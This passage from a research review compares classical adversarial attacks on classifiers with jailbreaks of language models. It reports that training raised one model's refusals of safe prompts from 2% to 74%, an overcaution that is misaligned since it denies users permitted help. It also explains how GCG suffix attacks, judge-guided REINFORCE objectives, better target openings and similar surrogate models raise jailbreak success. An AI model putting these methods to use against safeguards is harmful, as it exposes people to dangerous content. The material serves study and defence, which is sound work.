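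In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the directions do feed into something shared. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with crimes, declining tasks the model can't do, and pointing out that a question is incomplete. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. But adding any of the 11 to a model's activations had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and also more benign ones, much as a filter would if its threshold were lowered. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing context.

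Removing a direction is a harder test than adding one, because removal shows what refusal depends on, while a strong enough push along any related direction might produce refusals. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, most refusals of harmful requests disappeared. The models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities, or that treated the model as a person. A single score therefore describes safety refusals fairly well but misses part of why models refuse for other reasons.

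### The margin at the first token

The model's output probabilities offer a score that is easier to read. Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so the probabilities for the first token of a reply already indicate whether a refusal is coming. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a refusal, call the total P, and take the log-odds:

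refusal score = log [ P / (1 − P) ]

The score is 0 when P is 50%, about 2.2 when P is 90%, and about −2.2 when P is 10%. When selecting prompts, Arditi and colleagues discarded harmful ones that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above it. The score also measures how strongly the refusal direction acts. In Llama 3 8B, removing the direction lowered the average score on harmful validation prompts to −9.7, and adding it raised the average on harmless ones to 7.7. In Llama 3 70B, adding it raised the average on harmless prompts only to 0.1.

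Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, define a margin from two tokens. They take the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and subtract the highest logit among compliant openings such as "Certainly" from the highest among refusals:

Δ = ℓ_refusal − ℓ_affirm

The leading refusal token is then e^Δ times as likely as the leading compliant one. A gap of 1.5 makes it about 4.5 times as likely, and a gap of 12.7 more than 300,000 times. Li and Liu measured the gap on 520 harmful prompts in three small models, comparing the base version of each model with its alignment-trained version.

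| Model | Median gap, base version | Median gap, aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 14.8 |

The aligned version had the wider gap on at least 97.5% of the prompts in every family. The aligned models' first token was a refusal token on 92.1% to 98.8% of the prompts, so refusal of plain harmful requests usually begins at the first token.

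The gap is a margin because it measures how far the model is from preferring a different token. Unlike a linear filter's margin, it doesn't set a minimum number of changes an attacker must make. A word in a prompt has no fixed weight, so nobody can convert a gap of 12.7 into a number of words, and a short addition may still close a wide gap. Li and Liu limit their claims to the first token and to text appended to the request.

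Because a chat model's replies vary at random, its behaviour also changes less abruptly at the boundary than a filter's does. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats refusal as a probability. This probability rises gradually near the edge of the set of harmful requests, rather than jumping from 0 to 1 there as it ideally would, and the model sometimes refuses harmless requests close to the edge.

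They saw a severe case of this when they trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The model's unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals of safe prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Lowering a spam filter's threshold too far would have a similar effect. Training worked better when the data included pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one benign. On new pairs, refusals of the benign prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. Training can apparently change the boundary's shape as well as its position, if the examples lie close to it on both sides.

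### Extracting the classifier

If a model contains something like a safety classifier, it should be possible to build a copy of the classifier that makes the same decisions. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by taking part of a model's layers, adding a small classification layer, and training the result to predict whether the complete model would refuse.

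On ordinary prompts, a copy using 20% of the model's layers reached an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that are correct with the share of actual refusals that the copy catches. At a score of 0.8, one in five predicted refusals could be wrong and the copy could miss one in five actual refusals, so it is a useful approximation but not a close replica. On prompts altered by an attack, agreement stabilized only when the copy used about half of the model. Biggio and colleagues' warning about ordinary accuracy tests therefore also applies to copies of a classifier.

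One possible reason attacked prompts need more layers is that the early layers register that a request is harmful, and later layers turn this into a refusal. A copy made from the early layers would then do well on ordinary prompts, where harm and refusal nearly always go together, and badly on attacks that separate them. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) supports this account. Its simple classifiers could tell malicious inputs from normal ones from early-layer activations. In the middle layers, typically around layers 16 to 24, the activations of aligned models corresponded to words with a positive or negative tone, which gradually developed into the opening words of the reply. Base models from the same families didn't show this pattern. Alignment training appears to connect an existing representation of harm to the words that begin a refusal.

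### Recognising harm without refusing

A connection of this kind can fail, so that the model represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway. From the output alone, this looks the same as a failure to detect the harm.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared languages to separate the two explanations. Three open models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six languages with little text, including Swahili and Khmer. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages, so they were still responding to instructions.

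Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models processed these languages too poorly to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They computed a difference-in-means direction from the ten well-covered languages and used it to score prompts in the others. They measured the separation by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is random guessing. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the model answered most of the harmful requests. But the harmful prompts scored lower overall than their English or Chinese counterparts, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses.

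Suppose a model refuses at scores of 5 and above. In English, harmful requests score around 8 and harmless ones around 2. In Swahili, they score around 4 and 0. The score ranks harmful requests above harmless ones in both languages, but the threshold separates them only in English. This problem is common when classifiers are used on inputs unlike their training data, and the usual remedy is to adjust the threshold. For a classifier based on the direction, one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to find a better one. Adding the direction to the model's activations also restored many refusals, though languages with less text needed larger amounts.

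This supports the analogy. However, some prompts still got answers after Aziz and colleagues had added the direction. A high harmfulness score makes refusal likely, but at least one more step comes between the score and the reply, and that step can fail too.

### A decision at every token

A spam filter scores an email once, but a chat model generates its reply one token at a time, so it can start to refuse and then stop refusing. Arditi and colleagues show a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful content, and others that contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful. The first token is good evidence of how the model will respond to a plain request, but it doesn't determine the rest of the reply.

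*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls training that mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply "shallow safety alignment". A model trained this way refuses well when it writes the reply from the beginning, but has trouble recovering once a reply has begun harmfully. To fix this, the paper proposed training on examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn back to a refusal. This made the aligned model differ more from an unaligned one deeper into the reply.

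Some arithmetic shows why the later tokens matter. Let p_t be the chance that the model turns to a refusal at token t, given that it hasn't done so yet. The chance that a reply of T tokens contains no refusal is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

If a model refuses harmful requests at the first token 90% of the time and never refuses later, it answers 10% of them in full. If it also has a 2% chance of switching to a refusal at each of the next 200 tokens, it answers only about 0.2% in full. The first-token margin determines p₁ but not the refusal probabilities at the next 200 tokens.

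Partway through a harmful reply, a model's activations often still contain the information it would need to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn in a chat and inserted them again partway through harmful replies. A simple linear classifier could detect a strong safety signal in the activations at that point. The signal grew stronger as the reply got longer, and the paper reports the pattern in several model families, including Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. A nearly linear score is therefore available mid-reply as well as at the start, even while the model continues to write harmful text.

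Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can also reverse in the other direction. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning and the answer begins. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. The models that showed the drop crossed the boundary even though the user's request had not changed.

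The probe's high scores may reflect a harmful subject rather than an approaching refusal, because it was trained on refusals of harmful prompts and normal replies to ordinary conversation. If so, the plateau shows only that the model detected the harm. There is stronger evidence that something late in the process influences the outcome. Yin and colleagues found that some attention heads, which carry information between tokens, lowered the refusal score just before the answer. Switching off 3% of these heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the models refuse more often.

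### The same request in another context

An email's score depends only on the email, but a chat model also reads the system prompt and the earlier conversation, so its g(x) becomes g(x, s), where s is that context. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much s matters by keeping each jailbreak fixed and changing only the system prompt. The prompts used descriptions of five personality traits unrelated to safety, such as conscientiousness and extraversion.

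Without a jailbreak, none of the seven models tested gave a harmful answer under any of these prompts. With one, success rates varied widely between prompts. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of 50 requests in the default setting and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. The success rate of a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% under one of the personalities. At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. No trait was reliably safe or unsafe. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious personality added 56 percentage points to the success rate of one attack, 4 to another and 0 to the third.

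Park and colleagues then asked whether the system prompts were moving the model along a refusal score. In Llama 2 13B, they trained a linear probe on the activations just before the reply to tell successful attacks from failed ones. Across the default setting and the five personalities, the average position on the probe's axis had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack success rate. Some of that correlation is expected, because the probe had learned from attacks under the same six settings. In a fairer test, using role prompts shared online that the probe hadn't seen, such as instructions to act as a maths teacher, the correlation was 0.61. Park and colleagues don't claim that position on the axis causes an attack to succeed, but the result is what one would expect if context changes the starting score and therefore how far an attack has to move it.

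A margin therefore depends on the context as well as the request, and the refusal rate on plain requests doesn't predict how far the margin will move. The analogy holds only for local decisions. At a given token, in a given context, refusal is approximately linear: a score predicts it, changing the score changes it, and the gap between the leading tokens provides a margin. The older results should apply best at the start of a reply to a single request, where most refusals begin. Even there, an attacker would have to recalculate the ranking of features for each prompt and context, as with the nonlinear malware detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked, whereas Lowd and Meek could compile the ranking once for a spam filter. Over a whole reply, the model makes hundreds of these decisions, and getting past one doesn't guarantee getting past the next.

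## Minimal changes and maximum-confidence attacks

An attacker who can lower a classifier's score must decide how far to lower it. They can stop at the smallest change that flips the label, or use their whole budget of changes to get as far past the decision boundary as possible. The second of the seven predictions is that going further works better. Biggio and Roli defend this view against a large body of image research that used minimal changes.

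### Two objectives

A minimum-distance attack solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to x′ getting a different label from x

A maximum-confidence attack swaps the goal and the constraint. With two labels, it minimises g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, which is the problem Biggio and colleagues solved for PDF malware.

Image classifiers usually have many labels. They compute a score f_l(x) for each class l and choose the class with the highest score, so there are many ways to be wrong. An error-generic attack accepts any of them. If k is the true class, it solves

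maximise max_{l≠k} f_l(x′) − f_k(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

An error-specific attack wants one particular wrong label t:

maximise f_t(x′) − max_{l≠t} f_l(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Suppose a photo of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 4 for "fox" and 1 for "truck". The error-generic objective starts at 4 − 5 = −1, and the attack will probably get the photo labelled "fox". An error-specific attack aimed at "truck" starts at 1 − 5 = −4, so it has a larger gap to close. In an example from Biggio and Roli, an error-specific attack made a humanoid robot's vision system label a picture of laundry detergent as a cup.

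Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call these untargeted and targeted attacks, and study only the targeted ones because they are more powerful. Since some targets are easier than others, they tested each attack with the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one chosen at random. For a spam filter, the two kinds of attack are the same because each message has only one wrong label.

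### Sensitivity and security

Minimum-distance attacks came from an attempt to understand what neural networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a classifier's label. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, and found changes that people could hardly see. The result showed how sensitive the networks were, but Biggio and Roli object to treating it as a test of security, because an attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary.

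Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 0, a spam message scores 1.8, and each innocent word added lowers the score by 0.95. Two added words bring it to −0.1, where a minimum-distance attack stops. Four bring it to −2. Both versions pass, but if the filter's owner lowers the threshold to −0.5, the filter catches the first and still passes the second. The extra words also help an attacker whose surrogate is slightly wrong. If the real filter scores every message 0.5 higher than the surrogate, the two versions score 0.4 and −1.5, and only the second gets through.

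Biggio and Roli also point out that minimum-distance attacks only support claims about the average change an attacker needs. Suppose nine spams out of ten need 15 added words and the tenth needs one. The average is 13.6, yet a spammer who adds a single word gets 10% of the spam through. Reporting every distance instead of the average fixes this problem, because an input can evade a known classifier within a budget exactly when its smallest evasive change fits that budget. It doesn't help if the threshold moves or the surrogate is wrong.

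An average can also mislead when the attack that produced it was weak, because the smallest change an attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest change that exists. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed training a second network on the output probabilities of a first one. On one of the two networks tested, an attacker then had to change an average of 14.08% of input features, up from 1.55%, and the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. Distillation also shrank some gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, which left them almost useless to attacks that rely on gradients. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

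Their attack combines the two objectives. It still looks for a small change, but a confidence parameter, κ, sets how far past the boundary the result has to be. If Z_i is the logit for class i and t is the target class, the altered image has to satisfy

Z_t(x′) − max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) ≥ κ

With κ = 0 this is an ordinary minimum-distance attack. A higher κ requires a larger change and produces a more confident mistake. Carlini and Wagner built high-confidence examples on an undefended network and showed that these examples also fooled the distilled one. For this reason, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) chose maximum-confidence attacks for their experiments in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

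### An agreeing opening as the target

The best-known automated jailbreak has nearly the same form. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, added a suffix to a harmful request and chose its tokens to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. If x is the request, s the suffix and y* the agreeing opening, the attack solves

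minimise −log p(y* | x, s) over all suffixes s of a fixed length

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. An opening with a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and one with 50% gives 0.7. The attack is error-specific because it aims at one particular output. It is also close to a maximum-confidence attack, because the suffix length limits how many tokens it can change (20 in most of the experiments) and it gains nothing by changing fewer.

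Zou and colleagues chose not to target a complete harmful answer because many different answers would serve the attacker, and a suffix built for one answer would be tied to one request. They expected that once a model had started to agree, it would go on to give the harmful content. They also made the opening repeat the request, since a suffix that only made the first word agreeable might do so by changing the subject.

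Searching for the suffix is the hard part because tokens can't be changed gradually. The gradient approximates the effect of a small step, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but replacing a token is a full step, and its effect may be very different. Suppose that moving a fraction u of the way from one token to another changes the loss by −u + 3u². The slope at u = 0 is −1, which suggests that the swap will lower the loss by 1. But the only possible swap is u = 1, which raises the loss by 2.

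The attack, which Zou and colleagues named Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses gradients only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlist and keeps the replacement that actually lowers the loss most. Checking every replacement would take too long. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* explains that models like Llama have about 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has some 640,000 possible single-token changes.

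To compare search methods, Zou and colleagues tried to make two open models produce 100 exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna 7B and 57% with Llama 2 7B. AutoPrompt, a similar method that considers replacements at only one position per step, succeeded on 25% and 3%. PEZ and GBDA, which use gradients in different ways, produced none of the strings on either model.

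### Margin when replies are random

A spam that scores −0.1 gets through a fixed filter as reliably as one that scores −2. A chat model's replies vary, so a jailbreak that barely crosses the boundary will often fail. In a simplified model, a reply begins with either a refusal or an agreement, and m is the agreement's lead in logits. This is Li and Liu's logit gap with the sign reversed. The chance of agreement follows a logistic curve:

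P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

An attack with a score of m = 0.1 gets the model to agree in 52% of samples, and one with a score of 3 does so in 95%. If the attacker needs five agreements in a row, for example because a task has five steps, the chances of success fall to about 4% and 78%. An evaluation that always takes the most likely token would rate the two attacks equally. But an attacker who needs only one success and can ask repeatedly benefits much less from a high score.

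Li and Liu provide some evidence that the margin matters in practice. They compared several kinds of suffix, and those that left a smaller gap between refusal and agreement generally succeeded more often, where success meant that the model complied and stayed on topic. They regard this mainly as a consistency check because they had designed their own suffixes to close the gap, but the pattern also appeared with random suffixes.

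*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that makes the model as undecided as possible about its first token, rather than confident, by maximising the entropy of the token probabilities. The paper compares this with the usual attack, which aims for an agreeing opening, using the same search method for 250 steps. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply, as scored by a judge model called StrongREJECT. One of the models has circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model so that its internal activations break down when it starts to produce harmful content. Another was trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening.

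| Model | Agreeing opening, 1 sample | Undecided first token, 1 sample | Agreeing opening, 50 samples | Undecided first token, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

With one sample, aiming for a confident opening worked better on all four models, though the differences on the two defended models were tiny. With 50 samples, each objective worked better on two models. This is roughly what the logistic model predicts, since a large margin makes a single attempt more reliable, but an attacker with many attempts doesn't need one.

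### When the opening succeeds and the attack fails

A spam email that scores below zero reaches the inbox, so a lower score can only help the spammer. In a jailbreak, the score measures how likely the opening of the model's response is, but the attacker wants the text that follows it.

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four open models and labelled the replies by hand. A reply counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed. Attacks that reached a lower loss got fewer direct refusals but more replies that stopped after the opening, wandered off topic or treated the request as a joke. The failure rate stayed above 80% even at the lowest losses.

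The search method might have caused the failures, so Zhu and colleagues also wrote the agreeing opening into the model's reply themselves and let the model continue. This brings the loss to zero, as if the attack had given the model unlimited confidence in the target. The model no longer refused directly, but the success rate was not much higher than before because incomplete and unfaithful replies were still common.

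Llama 2 and Gemma 2 both resisted about 90% of the attacks, but in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused and nearly always gave an incomplete or unfaithful reply. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models to correct themselves after this well-known opening. If so, the defenders have moved the decision to a later part of the reply, which the attack's score doesn't measure.

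Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call the agreeing-opening objective inconsistent, meaning that a better score doesn't always make a stronger attack. In one of their examples, the attack raised the probability of the opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then finished the reply harmlessly. Suppose prompt A produces the opening 90% of the time and 10% of those replies are harmful, while prompt B produces it 40% of the time and half of those replies are harmful. A scores higher on the objective, although it yields harmful replies only 9% of the time, compared with 20% for B.

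### No single target class

Neither an error-generic nor an error-specific goal matches what a jailbreaker wants. Under an error-generic goal, any output except a refusal would count as a success, which is how the early phrase-matching tests worked. The list of refusal phrases in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) included "I'm sorry" and "illegal", so gibberish would count as a success and a harmful answer that called the act illegal would not. Under an error-specific goal, only one exact text would count, even though many others would be just as useful to the attacker.

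The attacker really wants any reply from a large set. If Y_x is the set of all replies that would count as harmful answers to request x, the ideal objective in *AdvPrefix* is

minimise −log Σ_{y ∈ Y_x} p(y | x′)

Nobody can compute this sum because the set contains too many replies to list. Zhu and colleagues instead looked for openings that a given model produces readily and tends to follow with a complete answer. Using these as targets raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%. The attack was still error-specific, so much of its earlier failure came from the choice of target. Llama 3's resistance to the standard opening was poor evidence that it would resist others.

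Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed target altogether. Their attack samples replies from the model during the search, has a judge give each one a harm score h(y) between 0 and 1, and solves

maximise E[h(y)], where y is a random reply to x′

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this is the chance of getting a harmful reply. The objective favours prompts that make the more harmful sampled replies more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. With the rest of GCG unchanged, it raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. On a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, the rate rose from 2% to 23%, so an evaluation that optimised only for the agreeing opening would have made that defence look almost perfect.

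These gains could partly reflect flaws in the judge, because in the GCG experiments the same judge guided the attack and graded the results. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in a random sample of replies. They also tried a different search method, using one judge to guide the attack and another to grade the results. Its success rate rose from 56% to 82% on Gemma 1.1 2B but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B, so the improvement doesn't depend on using the same judge for both.

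Their experiments also show that the gradient contributes little compared with the objective. Choosing replacement tokens at random worked worse than using gradients, so the gradients contain some information. But random replacements still beat standard GCG by a large margin when the best candidate was selected using the harm-based objective.

### Fewer refusals, no more harm

Beyer and colleagues tracked the harm scores of sampled replies during an attack and found little sign that rewarding harm in the objective made the replies more harmful. The scores fell into roughly three groups: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. As GCG progressed, refusals became less common, but the other replies were about as likely to be harmful as before. The same happened with the harm-based version of GCG, and Beyer and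 colleagues don't know why.

This is compatible with the higher success rates that Geisler and colleagues measured, because the chance of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful) = P(no refusal) × P(harmful | no refusal)

If 40% of non-refusals are harmful and an attack raises the non-refusal rate from 20% to 60%, the success rate triples from 8% to 24%, although the typical compliant answer is no more harmful than before. The older theory describes the non-refusal rate fairly well, since refusal behaves like a score that an attacker can push down. The harmful share of non-refusals depends on what the model knows, how well it understood the altered prompt and whether it changes course later in the reply. Beyer and colleagues tested only open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so this share may behave differently in more capable models.

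*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that even measuring an attack's outcome is difficult. In the study, people labelled 500 replies from Qwen2.5 3B, taken from an attack that tries thousands of variations of each prompt. Only 14% of the replies that one judge, Granite, counted as jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. But HarmBench caught only 30% of the harmful replies that at least one of the two judges flagged, while Granite caught 85%. An attacker who maximised Granite's score could therefore appear very successful with mostly harmless replies.

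Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges, which it finds apply different tests. HarmBench's judge checks whether the reply is an example of the harmful behaviour, while StrongREJECT scores refusals as zero and rates all other replies on how specific and convincing they are. Because a reply can discourage an act and still explain how to do it, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) scores separately whether a reply legitimises the harmful aim and whether it helps someone carry it out. An attacker therefore has no single margin to maximise for such a reply.

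The second prediction therefore holds for overcoming refusal but not for eliciting harmful content. Pushing further past the refusal boundary makes compliance more reliable, which matters most to an attacker with one attempt. Once the model complies reliably, raising its confidence in an agreeing opening adds little, and an attacker gains more from an objective that scores the whole reply.

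## Why attacks transfer between models

Attackers who can't inspect their target build the attack on a surrogate model, as some did in the PDF experiment. The third prediction is that such attacks often work on the target too, but it gives little indication of when. Attackers need to know which models are vulnerable to the same attacks so they can choose a surrogate, and defenders need to know so they can tell which published models put their own at risk.

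### How much of an attack carries over

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis and colleagues judge a transferred attack by the target's loss on the altered input. For a malicious input, the loss is the negative of the score, ℓ(x) = −g(x), so raising the loss lowers the score by the same amount. A hat marks quantities that belong to the surrogate, so ℓ̂ is its loss and δ̂ is the change to the input that works best against it.

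The derivation starts by approximating the target's loss near x with a straight line:

ℓ(x + δ̂) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ̂ · ∇ℓ

The dot product multiplies each feature's change by its entry in the gradient of the target's loss, ∇ℓ, and adds up the results. The sum is a good estimate of how much the loss changes when the feature changes are small, and also when they are larger if the target is nearly linear.

The attacker has to choose δ̂ without seeing ∇ℓ. If the change can have a length of at most ε, the best move against the surrogate is to go the full distance in the direction in which the surrogate's loss rises fastest:

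δ̂ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Here ‖∇ℓ̂‖ is the length of the surrogate's gradient, and dividing by it leaves only the direction. Inserting this δ̂ into the first formula gives the increase in the target's loss:

Δℓ = ε (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε ‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ

The angle between the two gradients is θ. Since cos θ is at most 1, the increase is at most ε‖∇ℓ‖, the increase that an attacker with full knowledge of the target would achieve.

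Suppose ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 2, and the cosine between the target's and surrogate's gradients is 0.6. The transferred attack raises the loss by 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6, while an attacker with full knowledge raises it by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. With two features, the target's gradient might be (2, 0) and the surrogate's might point along (0.6, 0.8). The attacker changes the features by 0.3 and 0.4. The first change raises the loss by 0.6, and the second has no effect because the target's loss doesn't depend on that feature. If the input originally scored 0.8, an attacker with full knowledge would lower the score to −0.2 and evade the target, but the transferred attack lowers it only to 0.2, so the target still flags the input.

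The attacker could make up the difference with a larger budget, since 0.83 × 2 × 0.6 is about 1.0. This is one reason maximum-confidence attacks transfer well.

### Gradient size, alignment and variance

One factor in the formula is the size of the target's gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖, which depends only on the target. If small changes to the input move the target's score a lot, the target is more vulnerable to attacks built on any surrogate. Stronger regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model simple, usually makes the gradient smaller. The other factor, cos θ, measures how well the surrogate's and target's gradients align. At a cosine of 1 the attack loses nothing in transfer, at 0 it has no effect, and below 0 it makes the target more likely to flag the input.

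Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variance of the surrogate's loss. The formula describes a single step along a straight line, but a real attack takes many steps and can end in a dip in the score that exists only because of the particular examples the surrogate was trained on. To measure this risk, they train surrogates on different samples from the same source and compute how much the loss on a given input varies between them:

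V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

If an input's losses on three such surrogates are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. Losses of −2, 1 and 4 have the same average, but success on one surrogate is then only weak evidence that the attack will work on the others or on the target.

A simple, strongly regularised surrogate is therefore the better choice for attacking an unknown classifier, even if the target is complex. Its loss is smoother and changes less when it is trained on a different sample of data, so the attack is less likely to exploit a quirk of that surrogate.

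Gradient size and variance are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm, so a neural network with smaller gradients than an SVM isn't necessarily safer. Gradient alignment is comparable across any pair of models, but the attacker can't measure it without access to the target's gradient.

### Digits and Android apps

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained target models on 5,900 images and surrogate models on 5,900 different ones, and the attacker never queried the target. They used several learning algorithms, including linear and nonlinear SVMs, logistic regression and neural networks, and trained a complex version and a simple, more strongly regularised version of each.

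For every algorithm that could be attacked directly with gradients, the complex version had larger gradients than the simple one and made more errors under attack. Gradient size doesn't reliably predict vulnerability across algorithms, though. The complex version of logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the models but wasn't the most vulnerable. Simple versions also made better surrogates on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate data. The higher the cosine between two models' gradients, the closer a transferred attack came to the damage done by an attack with full knowledge of the target.

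The second test used Android apps from the Drebin collection, each described by 5,000 features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to each malicious app but could not remove any, so that the malware kept working. The main findings held again, including the advantage of simpler surrogates.

Random forests combine the votes of many decision trees. They have no gradient, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to them, yet attacks built on other models easily fooled them on digits. One tree had a rule that called an image an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack changed almost every pixel slightly, so it was likely to cross some such threshold in every tree. On Android apps, it changed only a few features, which left most trees unaffected, so the forests were much harder to evade. Transfer therefore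 depends on the kind of change the attacker can make as well as on the two models.

### Strength and similarity

The derivation doesn't carry over neatly to language models. Replacing a token is too big a step for a straight-line approximation, and many jailbreaks come from people who never computed a gradient. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tests a looser version of the theory, in which a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it works well on the source model and if the source and target models represent text in similar ways.

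The study used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for about two million replies. The StrongREJECT judge scored every reply from 0 to 1.

A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores. Its success is the highest of the ten, and Angell and colleagues counted the jailbreak as working on the target model if that highest score was at least 0.5. A prompt that gets nine refusals scored 0 and one harmful answer scored 0.9 has a strength of only 0.09, but it counts as a success because an attacker needs only one harmful answer.

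To measure similarity, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded the activations at the last token, about four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations were closest to its own. The similarity of two models is the number of these neighbour links found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one. If the models agree on 60 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 60 / 140, or about 0.43. The measure compares only which prompts end up close together, not how each model otherwise arranges its activation space. Using harmless prompts keeps refusal itself from affecting the result.

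Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They used AUC, which here is the chance that a jailbreak that works on the target model was stronger on the source model than one that fails on the target. They calculated it for all 380 ordered pairs of models and averaged the two directions. Highly similar models never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks. Transfer followed similarity more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

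This correlation might instead arise because similar models often come from the same developer, who may have used the same safety data for both. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change similarity directly by training one model, the student, to imitate another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would still refuse them, but never used the other model's answers to anything harmful.

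In all three model pairs tested, similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. Training Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B produced the largest gain, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. After training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the model it had imitated, in every pair and at every cut-off for what counted as strong. This held for both the fixed set of prompts and suffixes built on the student.

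This is good evidence that similarity matters, but it doesn't quite prove that similarity causes transfer. Training also changed which jailbreaks counted as strong on the student. If the student became harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful prompts would still count as strong, and these would work better on any target. The gains in transfer also didn't closely follow the gains in similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

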